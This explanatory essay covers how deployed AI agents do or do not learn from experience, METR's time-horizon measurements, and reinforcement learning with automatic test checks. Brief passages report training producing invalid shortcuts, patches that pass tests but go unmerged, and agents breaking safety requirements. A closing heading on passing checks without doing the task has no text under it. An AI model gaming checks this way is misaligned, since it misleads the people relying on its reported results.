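# Skill at structured tasks and learning from experience in AI systems

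## What is fixed and what can change in a deployed AI system

Continual learning is the ability to improve through a sequence of experiences while keeping the earlier abilities that are still useful. People routinely do this at work. A system built on a large language model (a neural network that produces text) may write software as well as an expert, but its network normally stops changing before customers start using the system. The software around the network can still change. Much of the disagreement over whether such systems learn on the job comes from failing to distinguish the network from the software around it.

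### Two newcomers to a codebase

Suppose a programmer and an AI agent both join a project whose code is new to them. Both are slow to fix their first bug. They hunt for the file that holds the relevant logic, try several commands before finding one that runs the tests, and submit a fix that a maintainer sends back because it doesn't follow the project's conventions. By the tenth bug, the programmer knows most of this, including where things are and what the maintainers like. She has also learned things she would struggle to write down, such as a sense of which module to suspect.

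Whether an agent carries anything over from one bug to the next depends on its setup. It may start the tenth bug with nothing it didn't have on the first.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests nearly this situation. An agent receives 19 real bug reports in order, nine from a Python library called tablib and then ten from another called tenacity. Each comes with a fresh copy of the code as it stood at the time. The agent types commands and submits a patch, hidden tests check whether the patch works, and a fix in fewer steps gets a higher score. By the fourth report, an agent that keeps its experience should already have learned that the main source file is tablib/core.py, which tests go with it and how to run them, while an agent that starts from nothing each time has to find this out again. The tenth report is the first from tenacity, so what the agent learned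 about tablib's files no longer helps, and only its general debugging habits are still useful.

### What the agent brings on the first day

The *weights* of a neural network are the numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the others. They start out random, and training adjusts them. In *pretraining*, the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved each prediction. The developer then fine-tunes the model on worked examples and afterwards applies reinforcement learning, in which the model's attempts receive scores and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check such as a test suite. Recent training recipes have more stages. *Beyond Static Intelligence*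 (Asawa, 2026), a talk about the benchmark, describes some in which developers train several "teacher" models and then train a single model to match them.

Training produces one set of weights, which the developer puts into *deployment*, the period in which people or programs use it. So the agent already knows Python and a great deal about how programmers usually fix things when it starts on its first bug. It may well have seen tablib's source code in pretraining, since the code is public, a head start the programmer doesn't have.

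"Frozen" means that the weights do not change as the model works, even if a user tells the model that it did a good or bad job. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *Model IDs and versioning* that it never updates the weights behind an existing model ID and that a changed version gets a new ID. This policy does not cover the software that routes requests, screens them for safety and samples the model's output. That software can change at any time, and Anthropic acknowledges that this occasionally alters behaviour slightly, but these changes do not involve the model learning from users' bugs.

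Developers replace their models quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with training data that ends in January (*Claude Fable 5*), and Fable 5.1 on September 1 (*Claude Fable 5.1*). Its *Models overview* now recommends Fable 5.2 for the most demanding work. Releasing a new model does not change the old one. Fable 5 will stay available until at least June 2027, with the same weights it had at release.

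A replacement model may be better at every bug and still contain no information about this particular project. For its weights to hold what the agent found out on the first nine bugs, the developer would have to collect the record of that work and train on it. That need not mean starting again from scratch. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which models of up to 10 billion weights learned new text through further pretraining, with a small share of the old text mixed in and almost no loss on the original material. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, therefore overstates the difficulty when it says that developers must retrain a model on all the old data plus the new to update it.

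### What happens between bugs

A model by itself only turns text into more text. The text it can read while producing its next output is its *context window*, which holds up to a million tokens in the current Claude models. An *agent* is a model that software runs in a loop. The model writes a command, the software executes it and adds the result to the context window, and the model writes the next command. This software, called the *harness*, also builds the context and stores any notes.

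While the agent works on its first bug, what it finds accumulates in the context window and affects what it does next. Once it has found the right file, for example, it does not search for it again. This is *in-context learning*, a change in behaviour that comes from the contents of the window while the weights stay the same. According to Anthropic's documentation, its programming harness, Claude Code, starts each session with a fresh context window, and two kinds of file carry knowledge across sessions: instructions that people write for the project and notes that the model writes for itself.

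Claude Code's automatic notes are designed to keep the user's corrections and preferences, along with decisions that the code does not reveal. They leave out anything the model could work out again from the code, including file paths and architecture. An agent in the benchmark ought to know where the core logic is by its fourth bug, but these notes would omit that location, so a person would have to write it into the project's instructions. One reason to leave out paths is that finding a file again takes little work, while an out-of-date path can waste more effort than having no path. But on the tenth bug, the agent may still have to search for a file that the programmer can open from memory.

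Codex, OpenAI's rival product, differs in some of these respects. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, it can turn earlier threads of work into local files that record project conventions and known pitfalls, among other things, but this feature is off by default. If a team leaves it off and starts a new thread for each bug, Codex begins the tenth bug with whatever guidance the team has written down and no notes of its own from the first nine.

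### A rule for what changes

Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, a benchmark paper, put all of this into one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the weights, and s is the *persistent state*, meaning the notes, files, skills and other records that the system keeps outside the weights. The experience e is the record of what happened, including commands, their results, and any feedback or reward. U is the procedure that turns these into the next θ and s, and n counts the updates. For a frozen model, the update leaves the weights unchanged and gives (θₙ, sₙ₊₁), so anything the system learns from experience has to be in s.

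| Where the learning is | θ | s | What is left when the session ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the context window only | Same | Same | Nothing |
| In notes or skills | Same | Changes | Files that the harness can load into a later context window |
| In the weights | Changes | May stay the same | A different network, which behaves differently even with an empty context window |

The line between the top two rows depends on the harness. If the harness saves the whole transcript of the first bug and gives it to the model for the second, the transcript becomes part of s. Several of the systems that Asawa and colleagues tested work this way. Hou and colleagues do not count extra thinking as continual learning, even when a model spends an hour on a hard bug, trying many fixes and comparing them, because the system is normally unchanged afterwards. To count, something from the episode has to remain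 and influence later behaviour.

Different people control θ and s. Changing θ requires running a training procedure, which the developer usually does for a commercial model. The harness changes s, often by prompting the frozen model to write a note, so the quality of the notes depends on the judgement of a model that is not improving. θ and s also change on separate schedules. When a team switches to a newer model, its notes stay on disk and may still be useful. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites two systems, Trace2Skill and SkillOpt, in which skills developed with one model reportedly kept some of their value for others.

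According to Hou and colleagues, storing information in the weights takes the most resources but gives the most stable recall. External notes take few resources and people can read them, but a note helps only if the harness retrieves it at the right moment. The context window is the quickest to use, but its contents are the first to be lost.

### What continual learning requires

Older research defined the problem for weights alone. Tasks arrive in order, each with its own data and its own loss Lᵢ(θ), which measures how badly a network with weights θ does on task i. At step k the learner updates θ with little or no access to the earlier data, and tries to keep the sum L₁(θ) + L₂(θ) + … + Lₖ(θ) low. This sum fits a working agent badly in one respect, because it counts every earlier task forever. If a project reorganises its files, an agent that still navigates by the old layout makes mistakes,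 but its skill at the old layout would still lower the sum.

Newer definitions are looser and fit better. For Zhao and colleagues, an agent learns continually when it uses its interactions and feedback to update s, θ or both, with the aim of doing better on later tasks while preserving *useful* earlier capabilities. Asawa calls it sample-efficient online learning that is stable over long horizons, where "online" means that the learning goes on while the system is in use. For the agent in the codebase this comes to six demands:

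1. It must learn from few examples. The project has a handful of maintainers, and they will not review ten thousand patches while the agent works out their taste.
2. It must keep what is still true. The test command from the first bug should still be there on the tenth. For weights this is the famous difficulty, since training on something new can cause *catastrophic forgetting*, a large loss of earlier abilities.
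3. It must drop what is no longer true. Asawa's example is a database migration, after which columns have new names and a query that used to save time now fails. The agent has to work out which of its beliefs the migration has overturned, and leave the others alone.
4. Lessons must transfer to new tasks, though only to the right ones. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the case of a repair rule that an agent learned from bugs about boundary conditions. Through a shared memory, the rule can later turn up in its instructions for bugs about ordering.
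5. It must remain able to learn. Long training can wear this ability down in a network, an effect that researchers call *loss of plasticity*. An agent with notes has a comparable problem if it trusts an old entry over a new test result.
6. The cost must stay bounded. If the notes grow by a page with every bug and the agent reads them all, the thousandth bug is a slow one. Retrieving only the relevant entries helps, up to a point: *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that as an unmanaged store grows, retrieval gets noisier and old lessons can start to do harm when the kind of task changes. Claude Code simply sets a limit, and loads at most 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its notes' index at the start of a session.

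Some of these demands conflict. An agent that never deletes a note does well on the second and badly on the third, and one that wipes its notes every week does the reverse. Researchers call this a conflict between *stability*, keeping old knowledge, and *plasticity*, taking in new knowledge. Setting knowledge aside is also different from erasing it. Asawa and colleagues describe the ideal agent as resetting its repository-specific knowledge when it switches from tablib to tenacity. But nothing it knew about tablib has become false, so if tablib bugs might come back, it would do better to set that knowledge aside.

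### The claim that deployed models do not learn

Transformer states the common view that a model's weights are frozen once a company has deployed it, so Claude "can't actually learn from its mistakes", and that what looks like memory is a database it consults. The article compares the model to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

This is correct about θ, at least for the frozen commercial models the article discusses. It is also close to true by definition, because the article treats learning as updating a model's weights. But it is often false about the whole system. Suppose a maintainer tells the agent on the ninth bug to add a changelog entry with every fix. The harness saves a note, and on the tenth bug the agent adds the entry without a reminder. Its behaviour has changed because of its experience, and the change is in s. In some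 systems s stays fixed too, as in Codex with memories off, or in a program that calls a model directly and stores nothing.

The comparison with Leonard fits notes, which contain only what a person or model thought to write down and may leave out the programmer's feeling for the suspicious module. It fits stored skills less well, because a skill can be a working program, which gives an agent much more than a clue to read. An agent that wrote a script to set up the test database for one bug can run that script for the next.

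However, a change in s is not necessarily an improvement, which is the better reason to be sceptical of agents that keep notes. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments, and the best system Asawa and colleagues tested achieved only about a quarter of the improvement available to it.

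## How well current systems do at programming and other structured tasks

An agent that starts every bug with the same weights and an empty context window keeps nothing it learned from earlier bugs, but it can still be extremely able. It does best on *structured tasks*, which have a stated goal and a result that someone can check quickly, often with a program. Examples include fixing a bug so that the tests pass and proving a theorem.

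### Tests and proofs

Like the benchmark with the tablib bugs, older programming benchmarks score patches with hidden tests. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real issues from public Python projects, which people screened to make sure an agent could fairly solve them. SWE-bench Pro has harder repairs, many of which need changes in several files. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on it in June 2026, and Anthropic has since released two successors.

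A mathematical proof written in the programming language Lean can be checked completely, because Lean's software verifies every step. In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about a function that governs the distribution of the prime numbers. The blogger thezvi adds in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. Shortening a proof this way suits a model very well, because it can rewrite a passage and run the checker to find out at once whether the proof still holds, and nobody has to judge whether the new version is as good. Software tests are weaker because they cover only the cases somebody thought of.

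### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert, because benchmark scores reveal little about how much work an agent can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% *time horizon* as the length of the tasks, measured in human time, that it completes with a 50% success rate.

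METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks under roughly the same conditions as the agent, and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. The agent then attempts each task six times. The horizon does not depend on how long the agent takes, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

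METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns task length into a chance of success:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, p(t) is the agent's predicted chance of success, h is its 50% horizon, and β sets how fast success declines as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and p(t) is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two changes the exponent by the same amount as going from eight hours to sixteen.

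For an invented agent with h = 16 hours and β = 0.574, halving the task length multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by e^0.574, or about 1.78. The odds are 1 to 1 at 16 hours, 1.78 to 1 at eight hours and 3.15 to 1 at four. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, which the curve reaches at three hours.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
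|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 95% |
| 3 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 64% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 24% |

So the same agent has a horizon of 16 hours, three hours or four minutes, depending on how often it has to succeed. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons in this example is realistic, as Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% ones. The gap can also be much larger. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR first estimated the model's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%.

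An agent can consistently succeed or consistently fail at individual tasks near its 50% horizon. METR looked at how OpenAI's GPT-5 did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range around its horizon at the time. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running an agent again therefore turns only some of its failures into successes.

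### How fast the horizon has grown

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) summarizes METR's chart of the length of tasks AI models can complete. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, could complete tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached four minutes in 2023, and OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024. GPT-5 reached about three hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

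The last of these figures is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 66 hours. To place a model on the curve, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest. According to METR, only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and people had been timed on just five of those, so the times for the other 26 are estimates. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, in May 2026, it warned that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

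For these reasons, Cotra (2026) did not take the 12 hours literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, despite working at METR. But Cotra had guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and by early March thought the forecasts for software were much too conservative. Someone can be very unsure of a model's exact horizon and still be fairly sure that horizons are growing quickly.

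The estimated speed of growth depends on the choice of tasks. METR estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. When it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. This was because the estimated horizon of GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. With the new suite, the estimated doubling time since 2024 is 89 days.

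Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. The fitted line was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks were hardly harder for the models than tasks of a few minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though METR's chart shows both as a tenfold gain. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive than it looks, but the recent growth was all above 30 minutes, where the linear assumption holds up well.

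METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase every year. Because hard tasks were scarce, METR added some estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended.

### Tasks that need judgement

Models did much worse on the new tasks that have no answer key. In one, they designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the researchers considered none of the designs useful, though press accounts differ on whether they thought any were borderline useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than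 people did.

One explanation is that developers can check code and mathematics automatically and use the result as a training score, but they have no such check for a good research question. Newsroom America also relays comments from the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who was not surprised that models do worse on open-ended tasks and thought that understanding the gap would take much more work. Lack of context may also contribute. A useful new evaluation for METR has to measure something that its researchers care about and cannot already measure. A clever person in their first week there might not manage that either, so the results do not distinguish poor judgement from unfamiliarity with the organisation.

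### From passing tests to usable work

Programming has a similar gap between results that pass the check and results that people want. In a March 2026 study summarized in its *Notes*, METR found that project maintainers would not merge roughly half of the SWE-bench Verified patches that pass the automatic tests. A score of 80% on those tests might therefore correspond to about 40% by the maintainers' standard. METR interprets the result fairly mildly, as a warning about agents that work without human feedback or better prompting. An agent given one attempt and no comments cannot revise a rejected fix as a human programmer could.

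A patch can also pass its tests but make later changes to the code harder. As in a real project, agents in the SlopCodeBench benchmark have to keep extending their own code when the requirements change, and the code degrades over the repeated changes. Most programming benchmarks don't measure this because each task starts with a fresh copy of someone else's code, as in the benchmark with the tablib bugs.

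Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six recent models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Under grading by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, averaged 65% of the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. The tasks are a narrow sample from one small organisation, but such a gap between models with similar index scores is a good reason to be careful with benchmark scores.

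UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes ShellBench, which tests agents on even messier everyday office tasks involving emails, calendars, receipts, out-of-date information and phishing attempts. The most advanced agents failed more than a third of their attempts. The researchers ran each task three times under identical conditions, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded all three times on fewer than half of the tasks. About a tenth of the attempts that produced the right result still broke a safety requirement.

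### What AI companies report about their own work

The companies that build the models also use them heavily, and some now publish figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates success rates for agents working without human help. For research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The median researcher's daily use of agents in October would have cost $2,400 at list prices, so researchers evidently find the agents useful even though they fail at more than half of these tasks when working alone.

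The kind of work matters about as much as its length:

| Work at OpenAI | Estimated success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code to run models for users | 25% |

The figures for communication, analysis and infrastructure come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and cover August to October. The lowest figure is for a kind of programming, writing code for serving models, although programming is supposed to be what agents do best. This code has to fit a large existing system, which benchmark tasks usually don't include. TechRadar also notes that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct, so researchers still have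 to supervise closely.

Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Both can be true because a programmer may type almost none of the code and still decide what to build and reject the AI's early attempts.

Anthropic let METR inspect its internal data from August to October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. The article also says that Anthropic's researchers mostly used the models as assistants. In informal polls, staff guessed that the newest model let them work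 up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

Outsiders cannot easily check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also warned that the capability index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Even so, the assessment is strong evidence that skill at structured tasks is useful beyond benchmarks, since it is speeding up at least one company's work while people still direct most of it.

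### Objections to the horizon chart

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam says he thinks METR's chart badly misleads people about real work. Naam calculates from Google's and OpenAI's own figures that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI number already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations of METR's chart give task lengths 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's at the same success rate, and Naam finds that the gap is growing.

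Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for people who are new to the task, while the companies estimate times for their own work. Someone who knows the field may be up to ten times faster. Naam accepts this but points out that it does not fully explain a factor of 33. A tenfold difference would still leave a factor of about three at OpenAI and four at Google.

The length of task that agents appear able to handle also depends on the choice of 80% as the required success rate. OpenAI's two October figures were 46% success on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight. A logistic curve through them crosses 50% at a little over two hours and 80% at roughly 16 minutes, so someone could truthfully describe the same agents as good for either length of work. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks still doubled in seven months, so performance on real work is improving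 quickly too, though from a much lower level than the chart would suggest.

Naam's objection is strongest against people who read the chart as a forecast of what AI will do in a job. METR itself warns against this reading. It says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do eight hours of an experienced professional's ordinary work, and that agents do substantially worse when people grade the whole result than when a program scores it.

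Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, objects to the 50% threshold. After METR put Mythos Preview at about 16 hours, he wrote in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph requiring only 50% success "does not address reliable performance". He considers unreliability the central weakness of generative AI. He adds that the tasks are all software tasks, and that much of the recent gain probably came from tools such as code interpreters and harnesses. The ShellBench results support the worry about reliability. They also show how much the harness can matter, since GPT-6 Astra did better than Claude Fable 5.2 in a harness called Pi and worse in Claude Code.

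METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would ruin the measurement. If one task in fifty were impossible, no agent could score 99%. METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which are very similar to each other. That is plausible, but the 99% horizon could grow just as fast and still be much shorter. The hypothetical agent above would need about eight doublings to raise its 99% horizon from four minutes to 16 hours, which would take nearly two and a half years at METR's latest rate.

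Reliability matters less when failures are easy to catch. If a test suite catches every bad patch, an agent that succeeds half the time is very useful, because a programmer can run it again or do the job by hand. In mathematics, where Lean catches every bad proof, even a success rate of 1% might be good enough. But if maintainers would reject half of the patches that pass the tests, somebody has to read them all, which can use up much of the time the agent saved.

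Nathan Witkin makes the most sweeping criticism in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the chart reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers, partly because the human times come from a small and biased sample of people. Witkin also cites METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. METR's tasks involve no other agents to coordinate or compete with, and few require careful use of a limited resource or punish a single mistake. These limits are real, but "almost nothing" goes too far, because OpenAI's success rates on its own research work have also risen steeply.

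### Every task is the first day

METR's chart compares AI agents with human testers who, like the agents, start each task with little or no background. METR set it up this way to be fair to both. It advises reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and someone who already knows the project might need much less time. The comparison therefore leaves out most of the advantage that people get from experience.

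Long tasks involve some learning. METR describes a typical one as debugging a complex system in which every fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have tried. But METR runs each attempt independently, so nothing the agent learned carries over to the next task, or even to the next attempt at the same task.

Under METR's definition of a task, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. The 19 bugs in tablib and tenacity are therefore 19 short tasks, and an agent would get no credit for needing half as many steps by the ninth bug as on the first.

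The figures from real work do not show whether agents get better with practice. OpenAI's agents did better in October than in March, but OpenAI released new models in between, which could explain the improvement. To measure the effect of practice, researchers have to run the same model on the same sequence of tasks with and without its earlier experience.

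## Why training works so well on tasks that can be checked automatically

A model does improve with practice before deployment. Much of its skill at structured tasks comes from *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which an automatic check scores the model's attempts. The model learns from its own experience, but under conditions that are rare in ordinary work.

### One bug, eight attempts

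*Sandman* (2026), a paper on the infrastructure for this kind of training, describes how a model can be trained on a bug like the ones in tablib. The training software starts with a bug report, a copy of the repository from before the fix, and a set of tests. It opens a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where the model can run commands and edit files without affecting anything outside. When the model stops, the software extracts its patch, applies it to a clean copy of the repository in a separate sandbox, and runs the tests there. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, so a patch that fails one test gets no more reward than an empty patch.

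The model makes several attempts at the same bug from the same starting point. They differ because the software picks each token partly at random, using the probabilities that the model produces. Suppose that two of eight attempts pass. The usual way to turn these eight rewards into a change in the weights is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which gives each attempt an *advantage*, a measure of how it did compared with the rest of its group:

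Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the eight rewards. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each pass therefore gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. (This is the standard deviation as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) defines it, dividing by the number of attempts. Dividing by one less would give +1.62 and −0.54.)

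For each attempt, the algorithm computes the small change in the weights that would make that attempt's tokens more likely. It multiplies each change by the attempt's advantage and adds up the results. The update therefore makes the two passing attempts more likely and the six failing ones less likely, and the algorithm limits how far one update can go. The updated model then tries more problems.

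| Passes out of eight | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The model learns nothing from a bug if every attempt fails or every attempt passes, because all the advantages are then zero. A rare pass on a hard bug has a large effect. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves, and some developers leave the division out.

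### From competition mathematics to software

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made this kind of training famous. For an early version of the model, R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of imitating worked examples and went straight to reinforcement learning. The model made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 updates, each of which used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although the reward depended only on the final answer and the format.

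DeepSeek made much less progress on software engineering. According to its report, R1 did not improve much on its predecessor at these tasks because evaluating each attempt took too long for large-scale training.

By October 2026 developers could do this at scale. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes updates that each use about 25,000 attempts, 16 at each of 1,568 problems. Attempts average between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens, and 68% of the tasks involve programming. To avoid waiting for the slowest attempts, the software pauses them and resumes after the next update. Reinforcement learning for the larger model cost $2.6 million and raised its score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, from 58.4 to 72.6.

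The skill carries over to new programming tasks and new harnesses. Xiaomi's training raised the average success rate from about 50% to 66% in three harnesses that the company had not used for practice, including Claude Code and Codex. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a much smaller experiment, in which reinforcement learning on 1,700 tasks improved an existing programming model on all six outside benchmarks by 4.7 to 20 percentage points, so the model was evidently learning more than the answers to its practice problems.

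### Which step deserves the credit?

An attempt to fix a bug can involve hundreds of commands, but the tests produce one result for all of them. Working out which actions led to the result is the problem of *credit assignment*. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of training methods, explains that GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If a model spends an hour in the wrong file before fixing the bug, its actions during that hour therefore get credit too.

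Comparing attempts solves part of this problem. Suppose the model reproduced the bug before editing anything in both passing attempts and in one of the six failures. The advantages of those three attempts add up to 2 × 1.73 − 0.58, or about +2.9, so training encourages reproducing the bug first. Now suppose it renamed a variable in one of the two passes and three of the six failures. The advantages cancel because renaming was equally common in passes and failures, so the update neither encourages nor discourages it. The result from one group of attempts could easily be misleading, since a useless habit may turn up in both passes by chance, but such accidents tend to average out over thousands of problems.

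*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) compared GRPO with a simpler method that discards failed attempts and trains the model to imitate whole successful ones. The simpler method improved the model faster at first but then stalled. It also led to many more invalid shortcuts, because the model was trained to imitate any bad steps in the successful attempts. GRPO does not identify bad steps either, but it compares successes with failures, so training makes a bad step less likely if it is more common in the failures.

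This way of learning has poor *sample efficiency*, meaning that it takes a lot of experience to learn a little. A pass-or-fail reward conveys at most one bit of information, and *Rufus-Air* notes that in software each reward requires a sandbox and a test run after tens to hundreds of commands. By contrast, a programmer can learn to add a changelog entry from a single comment by a maintainer. Comparing her one comment with a model's millions of attempts is not entirely fair, because she also has years of practice. But that practice now lets her learn the project's rules quickly, whereas with GRPO the model would still have to add the entry by luck in some attempts, and a test would have to reward it.

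### What ordinary work lacks

The method depends on an automatic check, an environment that the developer can reset, many parallel attempts, and quick feedback.

Building a good automatic check takes work even in programming. When Xiaomi has a known fix for a bug, it confirms over eight runs that the relevant tests fail before the fix and pass after it. Another AI agent then reads four attempts at the task, looking for wrong solutions that passed and correct ones that failed. Most workplaces have no comparable check for whether a report was useful or a reorganised module is easier to understand. They rely on somebody's opinion, which may be slow to arrive and differ from a colleague's.

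Resetting the environment starts every attempt from the same state, so differences in the results come from what the model did. For office tasks, Xiaomi built local imitations of business software that it could restore after each attempt. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, calls for programming sandboxes that stay stable and reproducible when many run at once. *Rufus-Air* also discards attempts that failed because the infrastructure broke, so they don't count against the model. In real work, an employee can't unsend an email to a customer, and a failed database migration may leave a different database for the next attempt.

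An employee also doesn't usually get eight tries at the same task. For example, a maintainer who has reviewed one patch for a bug is unlikely to want seven more for comparison. GRPO can't learn from a single attempt, because the mean reward is then that attempt's reward and the advantage is zero. Other algorithms can learn from one attempt per problem by training a second network to predict the expected reward, but they still average over large batches of problems.

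Feedback at work can also take months. A badly designed database may cause no trouble until the company has ten times as many customers, and by then dozens of people have changed the system. The trouble could have many causes, and there is no otherwise identical company with a different design to compare against. Sometimes the feedback is hard to interpret. If a customer stops writing, the agent may have solved the problem, or the customer may have given up.

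### Learning that ends at release

A model trained this way has learned from experience, because its own attempts changed its weights. But its developers chose the problems, wrote or collected the checks, and restored the environment after every attempt. This learning ends at release. A deployed agent working on its tenth bug may be very good at reproducing bugs before fixing them, because it practiced in thousands of other repositories during training, but its weights have not changed as a result of fixing the previous nine.

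A developer could try to continue the same training inside a customer's project. Old bugs would be fairly easy to use, since the project already has fixes and tests for them. But for a new bug, the test that would confirm the right fix often does not exist yet, and writing it is part of the job. Two attempts to get around such limits are training on the behaviour of live users and self-distillation from written feedback, in which a model learns to match the answers it gives after seeing the feedback.

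### Passing the check without doing the task

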